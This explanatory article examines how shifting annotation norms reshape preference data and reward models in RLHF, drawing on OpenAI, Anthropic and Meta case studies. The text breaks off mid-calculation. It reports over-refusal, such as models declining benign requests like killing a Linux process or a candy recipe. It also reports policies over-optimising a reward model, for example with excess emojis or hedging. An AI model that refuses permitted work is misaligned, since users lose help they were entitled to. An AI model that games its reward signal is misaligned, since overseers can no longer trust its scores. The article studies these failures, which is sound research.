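# How changing norms for good responses shift the preference data and reward models used to train AI assistants

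## How preference data becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models that predict the next piece of text in a document. Such a model can imitate almost any kind of writing, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, and much of that training uses comparisons between responses. An annotator, who may be a person or an AI model taking a person's place, reads two responses to the same request and records which is better. These records are called preference data, and the standard the annotator applies is a norm.

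A norm can be a page of instructions or just what the annotators think a good answer looks like, and it can change. A developer that once wanted its assistant to refuse anything risky may later want it to help as far as is safe, but the comparisons it has already collected stay the same. Some of them now have the wrong response marked as better. Others are still correct but contain hardly any examples of the responses the developer now wants. How much damage this does depends on the steps by which recorded comparisons shape a model's behaviour.

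### From a comparison to a score

Preference data usually becomes a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy (the language model being trained).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the GPT-3 language model to imitate. They then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which assigns a single numerical score to a response to a given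 prompt. In the last step, the language model being trained, called the policy, produced responses to prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person judged responses in this step, so the contractors' opinions reached the policy only through the reward model, which had to score responses that no contractor had seen.

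Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is one reason developers collect comparisons. Another is that many requests, unlike equations, have no answer that a program could check. A reply to a worried parent, for example, can only be better or worse than another reply.

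The step from comparisons to scores uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these percentages, because only the differences matter.

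Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. For each pair, training raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push where the current scores contradict the recorded judgment. Reversing a pair's label reverses the direction of the push. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the predicted percentages with annotators' choices and found a close match for reward models trained only on helpfulness judgments.

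Reducing preferences to a single score loses much of the information behind them. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so many pairs would have no clear winner even for a perfect reward model. The preferred response may also be poor, since, as Lambert notes, it only had to be better than the alternative on the screen. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the qualities that the score combines. He adds that preferences drift during and after labelling. A record containing only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one does not include the reason for the choice or the norm behind it. Unless the developer keeps that information separately, comparisons from before and after a change of norm look alike.

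### One question under two norms

The most important norms here concern helpfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues describe a helpful model as one that helps the user solve their task, and a harmless model as one that does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. When the two conflict, a developer has to decide which comes first. During InstructGPT's training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

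Consider a user who asks which cleaning products must not be mixed. The policy might produce any of these responses:

- A refusal, in which the assistant declines to discuss dangerous chemicals.
- Partial compliance, in which it warns that some products give off poisonous gas together and advises using one at a time with a window open, but names no combination.
- A full answer, in which it names bleach with ammonia and bleach with acidic cleaners such as descaler, explains that both release toxic gas, and tells the user to get into fresh air after any accident.

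Under a cautious norm, annotators penalize a response for anything a malicious reader could use, so they rank the refusal first, partial compliance second, and the full answer last. Under a permissive norm, they give weight to what the person asking needs to know, which reverses the ranking. The preferred response changes in every pair, even though partial compliance stays in the middle. For example, an annotator comparing partial compliance with the refusal would record a loss for partial compliance under the cautious norm and a win under the permissive one.

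In the constitution it issued for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most of them would be curious or concerned about safety, and the facts are easy to find, so Anthropic considers it probably fine to say what not to combine and why. Claude should be more hesitant if the user asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases. For that request, an annotator following the constitution could well rank partial compliance above a full answer. So even under a permissive norm, more help is not always better, and the ranking of the same kinds of response changes from one request to the next.

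The constitution also warns against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and against giving a watered-down answer without telling the user. Under the second warning, two partially compliant responses with otherwise identical content could rank differently because only one includes a notice that something was left out.

Over-refusal means declining a request that the assistant should answer under the current norm. In a well-known case, a user asked Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023, how to kill a Linux process, meaning how to stop a running program. The model declined on the ground that harming a living being was wrong. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, attributes such failures largely to an overly cautious period of development and not to the training method. On that reading, RLHF worked as intended and trained the model to be as cautious as the norms of the time required.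 Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* describes a trade-off in which models trained to be more helpful may lean towards harmful behaviour, while too much weight on harmlessness can lead a model to withhold information even when the request is harmless.

### Three kinds of shift, and the loop that joins them

A reward model can go out of date even if norms stay the same. One cause is prompt shift, a change in what users ask. People who used to ask about bleach might start asking about pool chemicals or pesticides, and a reward model fitted to household questions would have to extrapolate. Casper and colleagues say that feedback should ideally come from prompts like those in deployment, but that a match isn't guaranteed in practice.

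Response shift is a change in the responses that annotators compare, while their standard of judgment stays the same. An early model may produce one muddled answer and one clear one, so the choice is easy. Its successor may produce two clear answers that differ only in whether they mention first aid. The reward model must then make finer distinctions than it learned from the older data.

In concept shift, the prompt and both responses stay the same but the judgment changes, for example from preferring the refusal to preferring the full answer.

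After a prompt shift or a response shift, the old labels are still correct, and the developer needs to add comparisons that cover the new prompts or responses. After a concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong by the current norm, and collecting more data under the old instructions would make the reward model worse. All three shifts can make a reward model disagree with fresh human judgments, which makes them hard to tell apart.

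In practice these shifts also tend to occur together, because RLHF runs in rounds. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and using them to train a new reward model and then a new policy, a cycle a developer can repeat indefinitely. A new norm changes the labels, which change the reward model, which changes the policy, which supplies the responses in the next dataset. A pure concept shift in one round therefore causes a response shift in the next. If users learn that the assistant now answers questions it used to refuse, they may ask more of them, which causes a prompt shift.

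The loop can also slow a change down. Suppose the old norm has trained a policy to refuse nearly every question about chemicals. The developer rewrites the instructions and asks annotators to prefer full answers, but the next batch contains mostly pairs of refusals. Annotators can choose the more polite refusal, but they cannot record a preference for a full answer that the policy did not produce. According to Lambert, preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current model or a close relative. Responses from an unrelated model would supply the missing full answers, but they would also introduce patterns of writing that the policy itself does not produce. Lambert also cautions that the need for on-policy data is widely assumed by developers but not well documented.

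Surprisingly few studies examine how a norm gets into the labels. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for InstructGPT's contractors, whereas Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In 2023, Casper and colleagues called the choice of instructions a second layer of arbitrary choice, after the choice of annotators, and said they knew of no public research on how the instructions affect the results.

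### The KL penalty and over-optimisation

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score without restraint. The common restraint is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; here the distributions are those of the responses that the policy and the starting model would give. Training then maximises the average score minus the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this problem:

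$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

The ideal policy's probability for a response y is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score r(y), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty, and a large τ keeps the policy close to the starting model. If norms change to favour full answers but the starting model hardly ever gives them, a modestly higher score will not make them common. Developers differ in how much they rely on the penalty. OpenAI added one to InstructGPT specifically to limit over-optimisation, while Bai and colleagues set theirs so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.

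Over-optimisation is training against a reward model until its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Lambert recounts that they used one large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators because human judgments were too expensive to collect throughout training. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then trained the policy against the smaller models only. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined.

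Over-optimisation and an outdated norm can look the same, since in both cases the reward model gives high scores to responses that users dislike. An over-optimised policy produces high-scoring responses that the original annotators would also have disliked. A policy trained on old labels may give exactly the responses those annotators wanted, so stopping the training earlier would not make it follow the newer norm.

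### What the evidence can show

Outsiders can seldom trace a norm's effect through the whole loop. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them, and that the balance of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models is unknown. Each piece of available evidence therefore covers a different part of the process.

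Developers' training records describe the loop at full scale, but instructions, annotators, prompts and models usually change at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change caused an effect. Researchers can use theory to derive exactly how a reversed label alone affects the scores, provided that annotators behave as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Controlled experiments let researchers test causes directly by changing only the responses or only the standard, but most of these experiments use smaller models than commercial assistants, and many use artificial labels.

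Cases from deployed products show what happened to users after a company changed its norm, though the account usually comes from the company itself. Audits of old datasets can count the labels that the current norm would reverse and show how rarely a wanted response, such as partial compliance, occurs. They do not establish how either affects a trained model. Studies of users measure which responses people prefer. This helps check the norm itself, because a developer can carry its standard accurately through every step and still have chosen one that users dislike.

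## What developers recorded as their data and instructions changed

OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022, and Meta in 2023, published accounts of collecting preference data over several months while revising their instructions and retraining their models. Those models are long out of date, but the developers wrote frankly about what went wrong. In March 2026, Meta published another account, about chat characters it deployed in 2024 and 2025, which includes measurements of how well older reward models judge newer data.

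### OpenAI trained on one priority and tested on another

OpenAI kept revising its instructions to contractors as they worked on InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues explain that some revisions cleared up confusing or inconsistent wording, while others came from a better understanding of what they wanted to measure. Early in the project, contractors marked whether each response was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph would do harm in a customer chatbot but could help train a program to detect toxic language. OpenAI relied instead on narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

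The labels that contractors attached to prompts also changed, so some prompts lack some labels. For instance, OpenAI reports how many test prompts requested advice but has no such figure for the reward model's training prompts. If a developer with gaps like these later adopted a new norm for giving advice, it would have to go through the old prompts again to find the affected comparisons.

The most important change was from prioritizing helpfulness in training to prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Under the evaluation instructions, contractors were to follow the new order for most tasks. They could favor a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or therapy. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from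 a customer assistant.

These two standards agree on many pairs. A full answer about which cleaning products not to mix would probably win under both, since it is much more helpful than a refusal and carries little risk. But if a user asks how to make toxic gas from those products, the training standard favours the response that complies, while the evaluation standard favours the refusal.

OpenAI knew about the mismatch. Ouyang and colleagues write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that prioritizing them in training would have required difficult design decisions. The model would have had to refuse some requests, and the right amount of refusal differs between applications. They also worried that the model might learn to refuse harmless requests, a problem later called over-refusal.

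As the training standard would suggest, the finished model usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm, and it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size when told to be as biased as possible. Even so, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time. That comparison reveals little about how much worse the mismatch made the model, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and was easy to beat. Harmful content was also too rare in the test for OpenAI to measure differences between models. To measure the mismatch's effect, OpenAI would have needed a second policy trained on comparisons that put harmlessness first.

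Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's habit of hedging came partly from their instructions. They had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they think the reward model learned this preference. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that no one could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers did not test their explanation by changing the instruction.

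### Anthropic's annotators chose the worse response

In a 2022 project, Anthropic had trouble with what it asked annotators to choose. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers to chat with an assistant that offered two responses at every turn, and the conversation continued from whichever one the crowdworker chose. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest response when the task was to get help, and the more harmful one when it was red-teaming, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. For training, Bai and colleagues then counted the response that red-teamers had passed over as the better one.

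Anthropic wanted crowdworkers to be able to trick the model as thoroughly as possible, partly for its other research on harmful behaviour. It had also tried asking them to provoke harmful responses while choosing the least harmful one, but some found this confusing and made mistakes.

Suppose a red-teamer asks how to make poisonous gas from cleaning products, and the assistant offers a curt refusal and a reply that names two products. The red-teamer chooses the second reply because it is more harmful, and the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. But the conversation continues from the harmful reply, and the red-teamer again picks the worse response at the next turn. Helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations deteriorated. The red-teaming data showed only what to avoid, and Bai and colleagues concluded that beyond the first turn,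 their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request would look like.

Earlier in the project, many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This made them much less useful, and traces of the behavior remained in later models.

To find the cause, Anthropic trained a policy and regularly scored its responses to new helpfulness and red-teaming prompts separately. It then compared these scores with those of the responses in the training comparisons. On helpfulness prompts, the policy scored within the normal range of the data and could still improve. On red-teaming prompts, it scored in the upper tail, where the reward model had very few training examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the policy for harmlessness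 and under-optimised it for helpfulness.

They think this happened because harmlessness, as they had defined it, was easy to learn. A policy only had to recognise a risky request and decline to answer, while being helpful took far more skill.

The harmlessness labels also contributed. Red-teamers looking for the more harmful response would hardly ever pick one that recommended therapy, so the labels almost never penalized that recommendation. Crowdworkers could follow their instructions perfectly and still produce data that rewarded a useless reply.

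Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much, because a flat refusal is hard to improve on if the only aim is to be less harmful. Bai and colleagues wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. The existing data had hardly any examples of this new norm for responding to dangerous requests.

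Anthropic partly solved the problem by including more helpfulness prompts when it trained the policy, but this did not teach the reward model to distinguish between a flat refusal and the kind of response a skilled negotiator would give. To address that, Bai and colleagues planned to collect new data in which crowdworkers chose the best response to a harmful request, and they advised other developers to do the same.

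### The harmlessness data stopped growing

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three batches as its models improved. The first batch used responses from its initial model. For the second, that model wrote several candidate responses, usually 16, and an early reward model selected the best. The third used responses from policies trained with RLHF. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, Anthropic added the latest comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave the new policies to the crowdworkers.

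| Tranche | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several responses | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies | 22,000 | none | 67% |

Developers kept collecting helpfulness data as the policy changed, but they collected almost no harmlessness data after the first tranche. About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons involved responses from the initial model, and none involved the policies of the final five weeks. If those policies had begun to answer dangerous requests differently, the reward model would have had no human judgments of the new responses to learn from.

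The accuracy figures measure how often the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on held-out comparisons. Bai and colleagues take the drop from 74% to 67% as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. Anthropic had trained the model on all three tranches, so the drop does not mean that it was out of date. Elsewhere, they note that very good responses are also rarer in the data and that two good responses tend to have similar scores. A response shift would produce a drop like this even if annotators never changed their standard.

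To test whether the newer data was worth collecting, Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with helpfulness comparisons only. It trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first tranche and another on about 15,000 from each of the three tranches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The total amount of data and the training settings were the same for both, so this advantage did not come from having more data.

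It might not have come entirely from the newer responses, though. Anthropic had changed its pool of crowdworkers during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought the quality of the workers had probably improved, so the later comparisons may have had better labels as well as better responses. But Anthropic also discouraged repetition, and the authors thought experienced crowdworkers might have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

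The crowdworkers' standards may have changed too. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings of Anthropic's earlier models were closer together than in a previous study. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but added that the crowdworkers' expectations might also have changed, because they had by then spent most of their time with better models.

Annotators with higher expectations may still prefer the same response of the two, so stricter standards alone would not necessarily change the labels. The labels could change if annotators also began to care about different things. Someone whose first assistant rambled might reward any clear answer, but after weeks of clear answers might pay more attention to whether they were correct. This could have happened without any change to Anthropic's instructions, which mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves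 what "helpful" meant. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons.

### Meta gave safety its own reward model

Anthropic had found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness judgments did worse than chance on the other kind. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with its own guidelines for annotators. For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and then chose the safest response, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had chosen the more harmful one.

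Meta also specified in its guidelines that a good response should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and, if possible, give further information. Such a response goes well beyond a flat refusal, and in many cases it would partly comply with the request. Meta revised the guidelines as it discovered new risks, so safety labels from different months may reflect slightly different rules.

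Annotators recorded whether each response was safe, and Meta left out of the data any pair in which they had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Touvron and colleagues reasoned that people would prefer the safer response anyway. But an annotator might have preferred the unsafe one because the safe one was too cautious to be useful. Leaving out these pairs would have made it harder for Meta to adopt a more permissive norm later, because some of the most relevant judgments would have been missing.

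The two reward models learned different standards. On pairs from the helpfulness data where annotators had rated one response significantly better, the helpfulness model scored that response higher 80.7% of the time and the safety model only 64.6%. On pairs from the safety data with the same rating, the helpfulness model did so 89.9% of the time and the safety model 94.3%. The gap is smaller there, perhaps because Meta also trained the helpfulness model on a substantial amount of safety data.

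During the final stage of training, a rule determined which score the policy received for a response y:

$$
R(y)=
\begin{cases}
R_{\text{safety}}(y) & \text{if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or } R_{\text{safety}}(y)<0.15\\
R_{\text{helpfulness}}(y) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it. Meta also tagged risky prompts in advance so that the safety score would apply to their responses.

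With separate scores, a developer can change the balance between helpfulness and safety without relabelling any data. If the developer lowered the threshold or tagged fewer prompts, the helpfulness score would apply more often. The safety model itself would stay the same, so if its annotators had preferred refusals, it would still score refusals higher wherever its score applied.

Meta trained its safety model on its own data and on about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had released, in which red-teamers had picked the worse response. A year earlier, Anthropic had found these comparisons inadequate for teaching good replies. Meta had started using public datasets while its own annotation was getting under way, and it kept them because it saw no sign that they did any harm.

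Meta collected its own comparisons in weekly batches, more than a million in all, and trained five successive RLHF versions of the assistant. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it isn't trained on responses from the newest version, so they gathered comparisons with that version before each new round of training.

Relying only on the newest material caused a different problem. Up to the third version, Meta trained each version only on the best responses from the previous one. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best responses from all previous versions. The researchers noticed the decline by reading the output and give no figures, but the decline suggests that a developer who discards all data from before a change may lose skills unrelated to the change.

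Meta also tested how much safety data to use. It trained six versions on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made the models much safer and left their average helpfulness score level, but they also refused more legitimate requests. Such refusals were very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for the sweet known as Christmas Crack. The average score didn't reflect these added refusals because it came from Meta's own helpfulness reward model on mostly ordinary requests.

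### Older reward models met newer data

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) quantified the kind of loss that Touvron and colleagues had warned about. Meta's project of that name produced 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Although annotators mainly judged which response was more engaging, the training loop was much the same as for an assistant built to be helpful and harmless.

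Meta kept four of these reward models from late 2024 and tested each on four batches of comparisons. Each cell in this table gives accuracy on static data, then on interactive data. Annotators produced the static data by judging responses at the end of finished conversations, and the interactive data by chatting with the character and judging each reply as it came. Guessing would score about 50%.

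| Reward model includes data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

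The September model matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of September's static comparisons but only 57.2% of a batch dated less than four weeks later. On interactive data, it did no better than guessing. The reward models in the table scored roughly 55–60% on later static batches and 50–55% on later interactive ones.

Accuracy recovered once Meta included a batch in training. On December's static data, the November model scored 61.9% and the December model scored 74.2%. Interactive accuracy rose by the same amount, from 54.6% to 66.9%. The December model did about equally well on static data from all four batches, so the earlier models scored low on later data mainly because they had not trained on it. Unlike the decline in Anthropic's figures, these low scores do not seem to mean that later comparisons were harder.

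Some of the disagreement reflects differences between annotators. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. Training a reward model on these judgments raised its accuracy by about four percentage points on pairs where all three agreed, but by only about one point when the test used one randomly chosen judgment per pair. Inconsistent labels can therefore hide much of a reward model's improvement. They cannot alone explain the low scores on later batches, because the labels were just as inconsistent after Meta added those batches to training.

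Nie and colleagues say the data accumulated smoothly because they deliberately kept the annotation guidelines consistent, making minimal adjustments as the product changed. The table offers some support for this. If annotators had reversed their standard between September and December, training on the December labels should have made the reward model worse at predicting the September ones. Instead, accuracy on September's static data rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.2%. If their explanation is correct, the old labels were still right, and the reward models needed examples of new conversations and responses.

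The evidence is not conclusive, because a large reward model could learn two standards at once if old and new conversations looked different enough. It might then apply the older standard to responses in the older style. Annotators would have to judge some of the September pairs again in December to rule this out.

Meta also changed some of the questions its annotators answered, in response to user feedback, new features such as image generation, and failures it wanted to fix. It kept two questions throughout, one about unnecessary refusals and one about stock phrases. Unnecessary refusals became much more common in the fifth and sixth versions, exceeding 30% on Meta's internal test conversations. Nie and colleagues connect this increase with over-cautious safety training. By the fifteenth version, the rate had fallen to about 20% on the internal conversations and to under 5% on conversations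 from real users, where it had once been above 20%.

Meta changed its annotation guidelines after a failure in the twelfth version of its model. Its reward model for user conversations scored the new version's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50–65%. A second reward model, for internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tried the new version on real users, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attributed the failure to over-optimisation. The model had also begun to use far too many emojis, so Meta adjusted the guidelines and its mix of data for the next three versions to reduce them.

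This reverses the usual order in the loop. The policy exploited a weakness in the reward model, and Meta responded by changing the standard for future labels. Later comparisons differed from earlier ones in both the responses being compared and the instructions given to labelers. Either difference could make a reward model less accurate on the later data.

Meta isolated the effect of newer prompts in one experiment. It trained two copies of the same model, one with recent user conversations as prompts and one with conversations from earlier versions, and randomly assigned real users to them. The copy trained on recent conversations did 10.6% better on a measure of how much people used it and 1.6% better on a measure of how many people used it. The prompts included the characters' earlier replies, so the experiment changed both the users' messages and the model's replies to them.

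### Changes that arrive together

The fall in accuracy on Meta's new batches is not enough on its own to identify the cause. In an ordinary development project, unfamiliar responses, new annotators and rewritten instructions can all be introduced within a few weeks, and no annotators keep using the old instructions as a control group.

To test how well reward models predict the judgments of new annotators, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the judgments of contractors whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the judgments of the held-out group. Changing annotators thus lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, far less than the drop of about 15 points that Meta saw on static data. But OpenAI had used the same screening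 test to choose the contractors who produced its training data, so accuracy might have fallen further with a differently selected group.

A developer could separate the causes by having its current annotators judge a sample of old pairs twice, once under the old instructions and once under the new. Differences between the two new sets of labels would mostly come from the instructions. Differences between the original labels and the new ones made under the old instructions would come from changes in the annotators or their expectations. The sample would have to be large, since InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons even when working on the same project.

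## What a changed norm does to a reward model in theory

On paper, it is possible to change the norm and hold everything else constant, which developers rarely manage in practice. Each record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a judgment z that marks one response as better. The probability of any particular record is the product of three distributions, one for the prompt, one for the pair of responses given the prompt, and one for the judgment given both:

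$$p(x,y_1,y_2,z)=p(x)\;p(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;p(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

A prompt shift changes the first distribution, and a response shift changes the second. A concept shift changes the third and can leave the other two unchanged.

Separating the distributions makes it clear which old data a developer can repair without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a policy that has moved away from the model whose responses annotators compared. They reuse the old comparisons, but weight each one by how much likelier the current policy is than the old model to produce that pair:

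$$w=\frac{p(x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2\mid x)\;p(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)}{p(x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2\mid x)\;p(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)}$$

The prompt terms cancel, and so do the judgment terms if the norm has not changed, leaving probabilities that the developer can compute from the two models. After a concept shift, the judgment terms would no longer cancel, because the numerator would contain the new norm and the denominator the old one. The developer could not then compute the ratio without knowing how annotators now judge the pair.

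An example with invented numbers illustrates that case. Users ask how cleaning products can produce toxic gas. The old norm favours a refusal, while the new one favours partial compliance, which here means explaining the danger and the first aid without giving quantities or steps. A full answer would also include the quantities and steps.

### Comparisons that the old data lacks

Suppose the old policy refuses such requests 90% of the time, partly complies 2% and answers fully 8%. The developer samples two responses independently for each comparison. The chance that one response refuses and the other partly complies is 2 × 0.90 × 0.02, or 3.6%, so 10,000 comparisons should include about 360 such pairs.

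| Responses in the pair | Expected number in 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Two refusals | 8,100 |
| Refusal and full answer | 1,440 |
| Refusal and partial compliance | 360 |
| Two full answers | 64 |
| Partial compliance and full answer | 32 |
| Two partially compliant responses | 4 |

If the developer now adopts the new norm and has annotators judge all 10,000 pairs again, every label will be up to date, but the numbers in the table will stay the same. More than 8,000 pairs contain two responses of the same kind, so they give no information about which kind is better. Only 32 pairs compare partial compliance directly with a full answer. If annotators choose partial compliance 80% of the time on average, the share in a sample of 32 will typically differ from that by about seven percentage points.

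Collecting 1,000 such pairs by sampling from the same policy would take about 312,500 comparisons. Creating them deliberately, for instance by instructing a model to write partially compliant answers, would be far cheaper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats this choice of pairs as a problem of statistical design. If all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach only coarse lessons, such as when to refuse, but labels for pairs that are too similar may be noisy and expensive. Anthropic's early red-teaming data lacked good replies to harmful requests, and relabelling could not have supplied them either.

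### Why a score depends on what annotators compared

A reward model can rank two kinds of response that annotators seldom compared directly. Because it gives each response a single score, it can use the 1,800 comparisons with refusals to rank partial compliance against full answers. This indirect ranking is reliable only if annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Reward model scores may not be able to match the preferences that a new norm produces. Suppose that under the new norm, annotators prefer either partial compliance or a full answer to a refusal 80% of the time, and prefer partial compliance to a full answer 80% of the time. These preferences are reasonable, since annotators can value any help over none and still usually favor the safer kind. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 1.39. Partial compliance and full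 answers would both have to score 1.39 above a refusal, which makes them equal, but partial compliance would also have to score 1.39 above a full answer, so no set of scores can match all three preferences.

Fitting therefore produces a compromise, and the most common comparisons have the most influence on it. With unlimited data from the old policy, the best-fitting scores imply that annotators prefer partial compliance to a full answer only 55% of the time. If the three kinds of response had been equally common, the figure would be 73%, even with identical annotator preferences.

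*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the dataset. Changing the mix of responses can change the scores, even with unlimited data and an unchanged norm, unless the Bradley-Terry formula describes the preferences exactly.

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that when a reward model is not flexible enough to represent human judgments exactly, the best fit to the old responses is generally not the best fit to the new ones. More data of the old kind will not remove this mismatch, which they see as a cause of over-optimisation.

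Munos and colleagues propose replacing the scalar reward model, which scores one response at a time, with a pairwise preference model. A pairwise model takes two responses as input and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. In the example, it should learn an 80% probability that a person prefers partial compliance to a full answer, however many refusals the dataset contains. The mix of responses would therefore not affect an ideal pairwise model, as long as each pair had some chance of appearing.

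That advantage weakens with limited data. The pairwise model still has only 32 direct examples, and a neural network with so few will rely on whatever it learned from more common pairs. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate's quality depends on how much data there is near each comparison, and say only that they expect a pairwise model to depend much less on the policy that produced the data. They present their text summarisation experiments as an illustration of the training method, not as proof that it beats RLHF.

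They also argue that over repeated rounds, developers could keep a pairwise model and add new data to it, but would have to relearn a scalar reward model completely. This argument is about response shift. A concept shift changes the correct probability for each pair, so it makes an old pairwise model out of date too.

### Old and new labels in one dataset

After a change of norm, developers often have many old labels and few new ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that old annotators preferred a refusal to partial compliance 90% of the time and new annotators do so 20% of the time. If 70% of the labels are old, the share favouring the refusal is

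$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$$

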